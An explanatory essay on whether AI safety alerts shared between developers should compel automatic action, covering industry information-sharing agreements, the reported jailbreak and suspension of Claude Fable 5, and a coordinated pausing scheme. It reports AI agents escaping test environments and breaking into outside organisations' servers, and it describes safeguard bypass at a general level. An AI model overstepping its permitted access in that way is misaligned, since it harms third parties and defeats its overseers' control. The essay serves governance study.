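# Should shared AI safety alerts trigger automatic action by other developers?

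## What shared safety alerts are and what they oblige developers to do

A shared safety alert notifies several AI developers of a safety problem. The sender may be another developer, a government body or an independent researcher. The problem may be a dangerous ability in a model, a way around a model's safeguards, a customer who seems to be planning harm, or an incident that has already happened. Several frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, agreed in March 2025 to exchange such alerts. A second, wider group proposed its own exchange in August 2026, after AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Both arrangements deal mostly with how to share information. What a company should do when it receives an alert is much less settled. It could restrict the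 model or user at once under a preset rule, examine the claim and decide for itself, or follow a scale that ties the response to the severity of the finding.

Suppose developer A discovers that a series of prompts gets past its newest model's safeguards (a jailbreak) and makes it write working attack code against hospital networks. A sends the prompts to developers B and C. A also closes the account of a customer who had been using the jailbreak, and sends B and C his email address and the name he registered under. The published agreements between developers do not require B and C to act on either message. Some laws require developers to report certain incidents to a government, but that duty does not cover how B and C should respond to A's warning.

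### Flags about models and flags about people

A flags a particular model or user as dangerous in each of its two messages, and B is in a very different position with each.

B can test the jailbreak without taking A's word for anything. It can run the same prompts on its own models, read the outputs and ask a security specialist whether the code works, which might take an afternoon or a couple of weeks. The result matters to B because weaknesses often carry over from one company's model to another's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a reporting system that copes badly with shared flaws. An outside researcher who finds a flaw in several systems has to file the same report with every developer, and reporting to one does nothing to speed up reporting to the next.

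B can't test the customer, and the evidence against him is in A's logs. If B finds his email address in its own records, it learns only that he is also its customer. B can then review what he has done on its own service, which may be innocent, or trust A's reading of conversations B has never seen. If only a name matches, B may also have the wrong man.

Mistakes also harm different people in each case. If B wrongly restricts a model, all its customers lose some function for a while and B loses some money. If B wrongly acts on the flag about the customer, one person loses his account. If C does the same, he may lose access to several leading services within a day because of a single company's judgment.

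### What a recipient can do

The possible responses run from almost nothing to the removal of the model or the user:

| Response | After a flag about a model | After a flag about a user |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | Record the finding and change nothing | Record the name and change nothing |
| Review it | Run the prompts on the company's own models and judge the output | Look for matching accounts and examine their activity |
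| Restrict provisionally | Block the topic or switch off a tool at once, until a review confirms the block or a set date ends it | Limit or suspend the account for a fixed period while staff look into it |
| Restrict until cleared | Keep the block until tests show that the danger has gone | Keep the suspension until somebody clears the user |
| Withdraw | Take the model out of service or go back to an earlier version | Close the account for good |

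The third and fourth rows look the same on the first day. They differ if nobody does the review, which could well happen in a busy safety team. A provisional restriction then lapses and the user or model returns to normal, while a restriction until cleared stays in place, perhaps for months, without anyone having decided to keep it.

Developers have the technical means for most of this. They can tighten a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, and some can do much more. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that surveys AI companies on their safety practices, published OpenAI's statement that it can rapidly roll back a model worldwide and restrict functions such as tool use. OpenAI said it had used the rollback within the previous year, on an update to its GPT-4o model that was too flattering.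 Z.ai, a Chinese developer, claimed it could return to an earlier version globally within 12 hours and had tested both a full rollback and a rapid restriction of capabilities. These are the companies' own accounts. Suspending a model is one of the stronger responses, as happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after a reported jailbreak.

Agents may be harder to contain than chatbots. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a workshop that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in May 2026. Participants pointed out that an agent may have access to many tools and connected services, so isolating one machine may not stop it. They wanted more work on containment that follows the agent's permissions and on revoking its credentials. A rule that requires B to "restrict" an agent would have to specify which permissions B should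 remove.

Whether an alert is binding is separate from whether the response to it is automatic. An alert is binding if its recipient has a legal or contractual duty to take the stated action, and non-binding if the recipient may do nothing. An action is automatic if it follows from the alert under a rule fixed beforehand, without the recipient first judging the case. B could promise by contract to review every alert from A within 24 hours, which would make the alerts binding but leave B to judge each case. Or B could set up its systems to block any jailbreak that A sends, while remaining free to drop the arrangement at any time. People who call for "automatic action" usually seem to want both features, but a particular proposal may not need both.

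### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The most established channel belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build secure ways of sharing information on AI risks. All its member firms had signed an information-sharing agreement by March 2025, when it published *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Sharing is voluntary and was then open only to members. Six companies took part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

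Information must fall into one of three categories. The first is vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (tampering with the material a model learns from). The second is "threats", which are attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page includes potential threat actors among its examples. The third is "capabilities of concern", which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, for instance in developing chemical or biological weapons, in offensive hacking or in acting autonomously.

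Flags about people would have to be shared as threats, but some don't clearly fit the definition. Someone who steals a model's weights or attacks its safeguards is plainly a threat. A paying customer who asks an unmodified model for help with a crime, and gets it, hasn't obviously gained unauthorised access to anything or manipulated anything. The customer in the example used a jailbreak, so he probably counts as a threat.

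The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief dated 12 May, lists nine ways members may use the information they receive. They may use it to improve threat detection, inform the safety side of model development, strengthen incident response plans, design evaluations, improve safeguards, carry out safety research, write internal safety policies, improve misuse monitoring, and find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems.

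All nine items on the list are permissions. B may use A's prompts to repair its own model, but the Forum states no duty or deadline for doing so. The list doesn't mention suspending a customer. B could presumably use A's tip to watch for the man's accounts, since monitoring for misuse is on the list. Whether it could close an account on that basis alone depends on wording the Forum hasn't made public.

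The agreement's text would settle whether members must respond to an alert, but the Forum has published only descriptions of it. The Future of Life Institute judged in December 2025 that the details of its implementation and use were unclear. A private clause could therefore oblige members to acknowledge an alert, or even to examine it. This seems unlikely, because the Forum repeatedly describes the arrangement as voluntary, and an industry body that had secured a promise to act would have strong reason to publicize it.

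Few details are known about what firms have shared through the channel. Early on, the Forum helped notify researchers at other firms about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on malicious use. By February 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also drawn on the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests in biology or computer security that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. The update credits the sharing with concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it gives no number of alerts, no response times and no case in which one company restricted a model in response to another's alert. This is decent evidence that firms share safety information, but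 it shows very little about how they respond to what they receive.

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum also distinguishes three activities that people tend to treat as one. Information sharing is continuous, runs in many directions, and usually happens before any particular event, for shared learning. Incident reporting is formal notice to a government authority after an event that meets set criteria, and is usually required by law or some other order. Incident response is the real-time work of containing and recovering from an incident, led by the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams.

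Under this scheme, A's warning to B is information sharing. If B then blocks the jailbreak, its action resembles incident response, although B has only heard that it might have an incident. The Forum describes no rule that moves a company from information sharing to incident response, and the question of automatic action is whether there should be one.

The Frontier Model Forum gives a reason for caution about filling that gap. Sharing depends on trust, and it quickly loses value if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss. The Forum therefore warns against designs in which joining an exchange exposes a company to reporting duties, because companies will then limit what they share. The Forum applies this to duties to report, but the same worry plausibly extends to duties to act. If A knows that its alert will force every recipient, and perhaps A itself, to switch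 off a popular feature, A has a reason to withhold the finding until it is quite sure. The brief also warns that a mechanism for receiving reports doesn't supply the staff or procedures to act on them.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then reported that three of its own models had attacked real targets during evaluations. On 27 July, between the two disclosures, a group of technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, which proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) a week later. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting.

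SAFE has deadlines, which the Forum's public documents lack. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), a member would notify affected organisations as soon as possible, send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days where appropriate, and give an update on its repairs within 90 days. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive also reports a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible data exposure.

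Under the draft, members would report cases in which an AI system enters or exploits another party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it shouldn't be there. They would also report certain near misses and keep the evidence, including the prompts and the record of each tool the agent used. An incident would be reportable even if the agent believed it was in a simulation. Axios quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable."

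In the draft as reported, these deadlines apply only to the company that had the incident, not to companies that hear about it. SAFE would study the reports for recurring failures and recommend controls that organisations could adopt. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the aim as shared learning rather than blame or enforcement, and names as its model the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary and confidential scheme run by the US space agency NASA.

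The Linux Foundation says SAFE might also publish detection rules and machine-readable policies, which would come closer to automatic action. A company could choose to load these rules straight into its defences, as it does with antivirus updates, without an employee reading each one first. This would work only for problems that a rule can describe. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who thinks many agent failures can't be described that way. He argues that when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have had, there is often no patch to issue and no signature to match. If he is right, somebody would have to read a good share of SAFE's alerts because an automatic system couldn't act on them.

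The larger difficulty is the alliance's membership. By 9 October it listed more than 100 companies, including Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) found that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were missing. Those are four of the six companies in the Forum's pilot, and two of them had the incidents that led to the proposal. Mark Weatherford, who heads cybersecurity policy at Nvidia, told Tech.eu that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He also conceded that market pressures would always lead some companies to ask whether sharing served their own interests. SAFE offers no formal legal protection to a company that discloses something damaging, which probably makes companies less willing to share.

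SAFE was still a proposal in early December 2026, with no public announcement of its adoption. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* page listed it as a current request for comments. The alliance kept recruiting, and on 19 October GitLab's *Building AI security in the open* (2026) announced that the software company had joined, but did not mention SAFE.

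### New commitments since October 2026

Governments and companies made further promises in the autumn. None of those made public created a channel through which one developer's alert obliges another to act, though several touch on the problem.

The promises to victims are the most concrete. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI identified the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing a public mailbox. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged in October that it should have been much faster. He promised in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* that OpenAI would alert affected bodies in Singapore immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred. He gave no deadline, so the timing depends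 on when OpenAI becomes confident. Lehane noted that some governments want a deep analysis first, while others want to know as soon as the company does. Developers who warn one another will face the same choice between waiting for analysis and sending an alert at once.

On 9 November seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, joined an appeal organised by French president Emmanuel Macron. Developers agreed to provide information about known risks and to provide for ways of interrupting their models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué specified neither a timetable nor sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth. The stronger responses in the table above require a shutdown mechanism, but the reported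 commitments don't specify whose warning should trigger it.

In the United States, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September. It commits them to internal controls, outside assessment and, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, regular meetings on standards and best practices. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists milestones for auditors, board committees and internal controls, but none for alerts between companies. A presidential task force was separately working on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The government's Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes, is also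 voluntary and handles software vulnerabilities that AI has discovered.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a body with more authority over its members, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, as The Information first reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). Its planned tasks include setting norms for how developers report safety and security incidents and finding ways to put the companies' earlier voluntary commitments into practice, according to a Chinese account by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Such a body could in principle require members to respond to alerts, but the reported plans don't mention this, and they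 leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments.

The closest thing to a live trial came on 30 November, when Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which are supposed to protect private data for decades. Experts noted that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were still alarmed. In response, an emergency Cryptography Incident Review Group was created to review the disclosure, according to the Axios report that appears in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Three days later, the White House, the task force and the accord's signatories repeated the government's assessment that the recent discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat.

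## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 after a reported jailbreak

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. Within days, an order from the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch the model off worldwide. Amazon also builds models and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so this is the clearest public case of one developer's report about another's model leading to its withdrawal. No rule among developers required the withdrawal, though, so it isn't a case of automatic action between them.

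### From release to shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in their software. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had decided less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model to the public.

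Anthropic relied heavily on safety classifiers to make Fable fit for release. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be asking for harmless things. Anthropic calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The later dispute is partly about whether Amazon's jailbreak got past this margin.

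Amazon's researchers tested Fable in its first days and obtained information that they said an attacker could use. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

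On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Accounts differ on how much time the company had. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it got a 90-minute deadline, with no earlier hint that officials saw a threat to national security. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reports that administration officials told the Wall Street Journal they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily. Both accounts could be true if the deadline came at the end of a longer conversation in which nobody had mentioned national security.

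The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time. By 10 p.m. both models were offline.

### Why an order about foreign nationals affected everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter prohibited Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

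The phrase "anywhere in the world" included the United States. Under the "deemed export" doctrine, giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The licence requirement therefore applied to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Toronto, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it had to either switch the models off for everyone or risk prosecution.

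Rules for automatic action could easily run into the same problem, because a restriction on one group of users becomes a restriction on all users if the developer can't tell who belongs to the group. The order also applied "until further notice", so the restriction would last until cleared.

The suspension's legal basis was questionable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who prompts Fable never receives its code or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so it is doubtful that Anthropic exports anything by answering. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's finding of risk some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person regardless of country. One customer, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June.

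The jailbreak can't fully explain why the order included Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had a less restricted model. Officials were also worried about who those users were. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved, among them a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release, and Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon over military use of its models. Given these other disputes, officials might have handled the same jailbreak in another company's model with a phone call and a patch.

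### How Amazon's finding reached the government

Amazon told Anthropic about the reported jailbreak directly, and Jassy told the government by phone. It is not publicly known whether Amazon also used the Frontier Model Forum's channel, or whether Google or OpenAI received a warning at the time. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, could not establish why Amazon had tested Fable or exactly when it first contacted Anthropic. According to Financial Express, a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, in which case Jassy was partly answering a request.

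Amazon has said little publicly and did not confirm the calls. A spokesperson said that governments often consult a leading cloud provider about security risks and that Amazon doesn't share the details, according to Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy stressed to Bessent his concern about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other developers. If their account is right, a warning about all frontier models led to an order against one company. It is unclear whether Jassy expected such an order, and Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had little obvious reason to want one.

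Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was not based on Amazon's call, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risk of distributing the model. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require them to.

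Officials may therefore have examined Amazon's claim before they acted. If they first heard of it from Jassy, they had about a day to do so. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, complained that officials had given the company only verbal evidence.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, he wrote that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had reported the jailbreak. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government then issued the order "reluctantly".

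Anthropic says it reviewed the finding and judged it minor. It had also asked an outside expert for an opinion. The company concluded that its product was safe enough and wanted to keep selling it. That conclusion may well have been right, but people who want automatic action worry about cases like this, where the company reviewing an alert would lose a great deal of money by agreeing with it.

### The return of the models

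Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. The talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place, but the two sides were working on a deal again later that week.

Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he had evaluated "diversion risks" (the danger of the model reaching the wrong hands) and found the safeguards appropriate. He reserved the right to change the terms and left Fable's restrictions in place. It was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with Amazon's concerns.

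The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Anthropic says it spent that time reviewing the report and the evidence with the government and Amazon. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). It is unclear from this explanation whether he had changed his mind about the original danger or accepted the repair.

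### The evidence about the jailbreak

Fable identified several software vulnerabilities in Amazon's tests and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models, including OpenAI's GPT models and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Anthropic used the results to argue that the jailbreak had not given access to any unusual capabilities.

| Claim | What Anthropic reports | Support from others |
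|---|---|---|
| Other models find the same vulnerabilities | Many less capable models could, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 | Security specialists say that such models can do similar work, but they did not repeat these tests |
| Other models produce the same exploit demonstration | Every model tested could: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 | Anthropic's word alone |
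| A new classifier stops the technique | It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic's word alone |
| The new classifier refuses more benign requests | Yes, during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gives no rate | One weak benchmark result |
| CAISI considers the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | CAISI researchers tested both and agreed | Anthropic's word alone |

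The second row matters most because a working exploit is closer to an attack than a list of weaknesses is. Haiku 4.5 is a small, older model, and if it can write the same demonstration, Amazon's finding is weak evidence that Fable has special abilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its statement on the night of the shutdown described the identification of minor, previously known vulnerabilities but left out the exploit code. That omission is a reason for someone else to run the comparison.

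Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, provides the best outside check. She helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her and gave her Amazon's paper, but she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper.

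Moussouris reports that the researchers used code with publicly listed flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Finding such flaws is much less alarming than discovering unknown ones in a bank's systems. She regards Fable's behaviour as ordinary defensive work and the order as hasty and misguided. Her reading supports Anthropic's claim that the finding was minor. But she doesn't report testing GPT-5.5 or Kimi herself, so she can't confirm the comparison.

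About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to rescind the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that Anthropic's strongest models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that withdrawing them hurt defenders. The signatories know the field, but Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's paper, so they were judging what models in general could do.

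Anthropic's repair is also hard to assess from the 99% figure alone, because the figure covers only the technique that Amazon reported and Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made. When the classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration. If it answers the redirected request, the new classifier does little to keep this information from an attacker, though it may still prevent the attacker from using the stronger model to build on the first answer.

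Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic admits a drawback of this kind, but nobody has published a good measure of it. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* mentions a drop of about 10 points on one benchmark since June, with the largest drop on tasks that involve monitoring software. This brief second-hand summary gives overall performance, which could have fallen for other reasons, and doesn't count refusals.

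CAISI's reported opinion is puzzling. Kessler said CAISI is the body that assesses models for the Commerce Department, yet Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed. The researchers may have formed that view only after the order, or they may have thought the safeguards were very strong by industry standards but still too weak for a model this capable.

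### Whether it was a false alarm

Anthropic's main objection was that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases. This is correct if any narrow jailbreak justifies a withdrawal. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and many security experts agree. But officials may have had a narrower standard in mind, such as withdrawing a jailbroken model only if its unrestricted version is exceptionally good at hacking, which few models would fail. Lutnick didn't explain in his letter which standard he was using, so other developers couldn't tell whether their own models met it. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks.

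The alarm looks false if Fable is judged against other models on the market. Anthropic found in its tests that an attacker could have got the same help from a competitor's model, and the order did not cover GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. But the alarm was real by the standard of Fable's own design, because the classifiers were supposed to block the behaviour and didn't. Anthropic responds that the behaviour fell within the safety margin, where it expected some leaks and thought them harmless.

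Sacks, who seems to have been comparing Fable with Mythos 5, described the jailbreak as a breach in the guardrails that separate the public model from the unrestricted one. On this view, even a small breach matters because an attacker might widen it until he has the full hacking ability of Mythos. No evidence has emerged that anyone has done so. Financial Express, citing Semafor, reports that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the same jailbreak, but the basis for the suspicion is unclear. Anthropic disputed the suspicion and said that the White House had never raised the matter with it. Anthropic also reported on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

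Officials didn't have most of this evidence on 12 June. Whether they should have acted before getting it depends on how likely a serious breach was, how much damage a few days' delay could have done, and how much the shutdown harmed Fable's users. They could also have asked for less than a worldwide withdrawal, such as a temporary block on the relevant requests while Anthropic, Amazon and CAISI repeated the tests.

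The exploit could still be harmful even if eight other models can write it, and perhaps all eight need better safeguards. Jassy was reportedly worried about every frontier model, which fits this view. DW reported that the government later asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, although the request may have been unrelated to Amazon's finding.

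## The case for automatic action

Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn over exploit code that other companies' models could apparently write too. The withdrawal was a mistake if the code was harmless, but if it was dangerous, withdrawing one model was far too small a response. The case for automatic action starts from the possibility that the danger was real and shared by several companies' models.

### Why a developer should act before it reviews

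Suppose five companies each sell a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus, and four of them block the topic. A determined attacker can still use the fifth. Customers banned from one service can likewise move to another. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) applies the same argument to training. Similar models tend to have similar abilities, so one developer may stop training while its competitors go on to build models with the same dangerous abilities. A single company that doesn't join the pause might be enough to cause severe harm.

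The argument is stronger for some harms than for others. Fraud will probably fall somewhat if four companies out of five refuse to write fraudulent emails. But one person determined to make a virus is hardly worse off if four refuse to help, because they can turn to the fifth.

Every company should restrict a dangerous model, and they could all do so after a review, but any of those reviews could reach the wrong decision. If five companies each have a 90% chance of correctly deciding to restrict, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five restrict is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The true figure is probably higher because the companies would be looking at much the same evidence, but it can't exceed 90%. An automatic rule would bring it close to 100%, though every company would then also restrict its models whenever the alert was wrong.

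A second argument is that the recipient of an alert is a bad judge of it. Alaga and Schuett think a pause could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, and the people reviewing the alert work for the company that would lose the money. The evidence will often be ambiguous, and even honest reviewers can easily settle each doubt in favour of a product they have spent a year building. Anthropic's review of Amazon's jailbreak was open to the suspicion of this bias. The argument is a good reason to take the decision away from the recipient, but an independent reviewer could solve the problem without an automatic rule.

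The third argument, about trust between rivals, depends most on fixing a rule beforehand. B may be willing to stop a training run if C stops too, but not if C carries on, because B would then lose ground while the danger remained. If both companies review each alert as it comes, B has to guess what C will decide. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, as writing in July 2026 that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". With a rule fixed beforehand, B doesn't have to guess. Companies may also find it easier to accept a rule before anyone knows whose model will set it off.

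But a promise is not enough if B does best by continuing while C keeps its word. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that whoever continues during a pause could inherit the lead, so the incentive to cheat quietly is enormous. The rule therefore needs penalties and a way to check compliance.

Alaga and Schuett admit that no empirical evidence supports the benefits they claim, which they base on general plausibility. They do cite a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that a company should pause development if it detects sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the question was about a company's response to its own tests, and many of the same experts might have objected to stopping one company because of another company's results.

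### The coordinated pausing scheme

Alaga and Schuett wrote *Coordinated pausing* at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and it remains the most developed scheme of this kind. It begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. A model "fails" such a test by showing that it can do the dangerous thing, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to develop a biological weapon. The scheme has five steps:

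1. Developers or outside testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
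5. Developers resume only when they reach a set standard of safety.

During the pause, developers halt current training runs, delay planned ones, and stop fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a finished model. They also restrict access to similar models that customers already use. They can't do that with a model whose weights anyone can download, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to release frontier models openly. Developers also stop publishing related research, so that others can't quickly copy the dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett are less sure whether companies should stop doing the research as well.

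The second and fourth steps are in tension, because fine-tuning is one of the main ways to make a model safer. Safety work therefore needs an exception, but some of it also makes models more capable. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power developers may use for this work, and capping the gains in capability. Without such limits, companies could improve their methods throughout the pause and make a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

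To resume, a developer might have to meet a higher standard than the one that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. Alaga and Schuett don't specify either threshold. They expect the decision to resume to require a broad judgment of each case, so the pause starts automatically, but ending it depends on a review. The pause has no end date and continues if the review stalls, so it is a restriction until cleared rather than a provisional one.

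The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has power over the recipient, B, after A's model fails:

| Version | Why B would pause | Who tells B | Who checks on B | Who decides when B resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | A, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | B |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among developers | A | The other developers, who can claim penalties | The developers together |
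| Mutual auditor | Contracts with one auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A law | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

The voluntary version is not automatic, since B can read A's results and do nothing. The two contractual versions are automatic and make the alerts binding. The legal version is probably automatic too. Alaga and Schuett write at one point that the regulator would be "asking" other developers to suspend similar work, but the regulator would also enforce the pause, so they presumably mean an order.

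They like the voluntary version least and eventually want a legal requirement. They consider a shared auditor close to the best compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. With a contract, B could break it and pay the penalty, unless the penalty is large enough to hurt.

Alaga and Schuett also suggested that the Frontier Model Forum make pausing a condition of membership. A member would tell the Forum when its model failed, the Forum would tell the other members, and they would pause. The Forum has since built a channel for sharing these reports, but it has not announced any requirement to pause.

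### An example with two developers

In the version with a shared auditor, developer A is training a new model, and the auditor finds that the model can guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus. Developer B is halfway through training a model of about the same size on much the same scientific literature. B also sells an older model to the public.

Developer A stops its training run and moves the model to isolated machines to prevent theft. It restricts any similar models already on sale and holds back papers that would help others build one. The auditor then notifies developer B, which halts its half-finished run, postpones the next one and withholds its own related papers. If B's older model counts as similar, B restricts that as well. B can't avoid these steps by first showing that its model passes the virus test.

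Suppose the investigation takes five weeks. A and the auditor trace the ability to a collection of virology papers in the training data, and A produces a version of the model without it. The auditor tests this version more rigorously than before and allows A to continue. B checks its own data for the same papers. If it finds them, the pause has kept B from unknowingly building the same ability. If it doesn't, B has lost five weeks for very little, but nobody could have told B on the first day which it would be.

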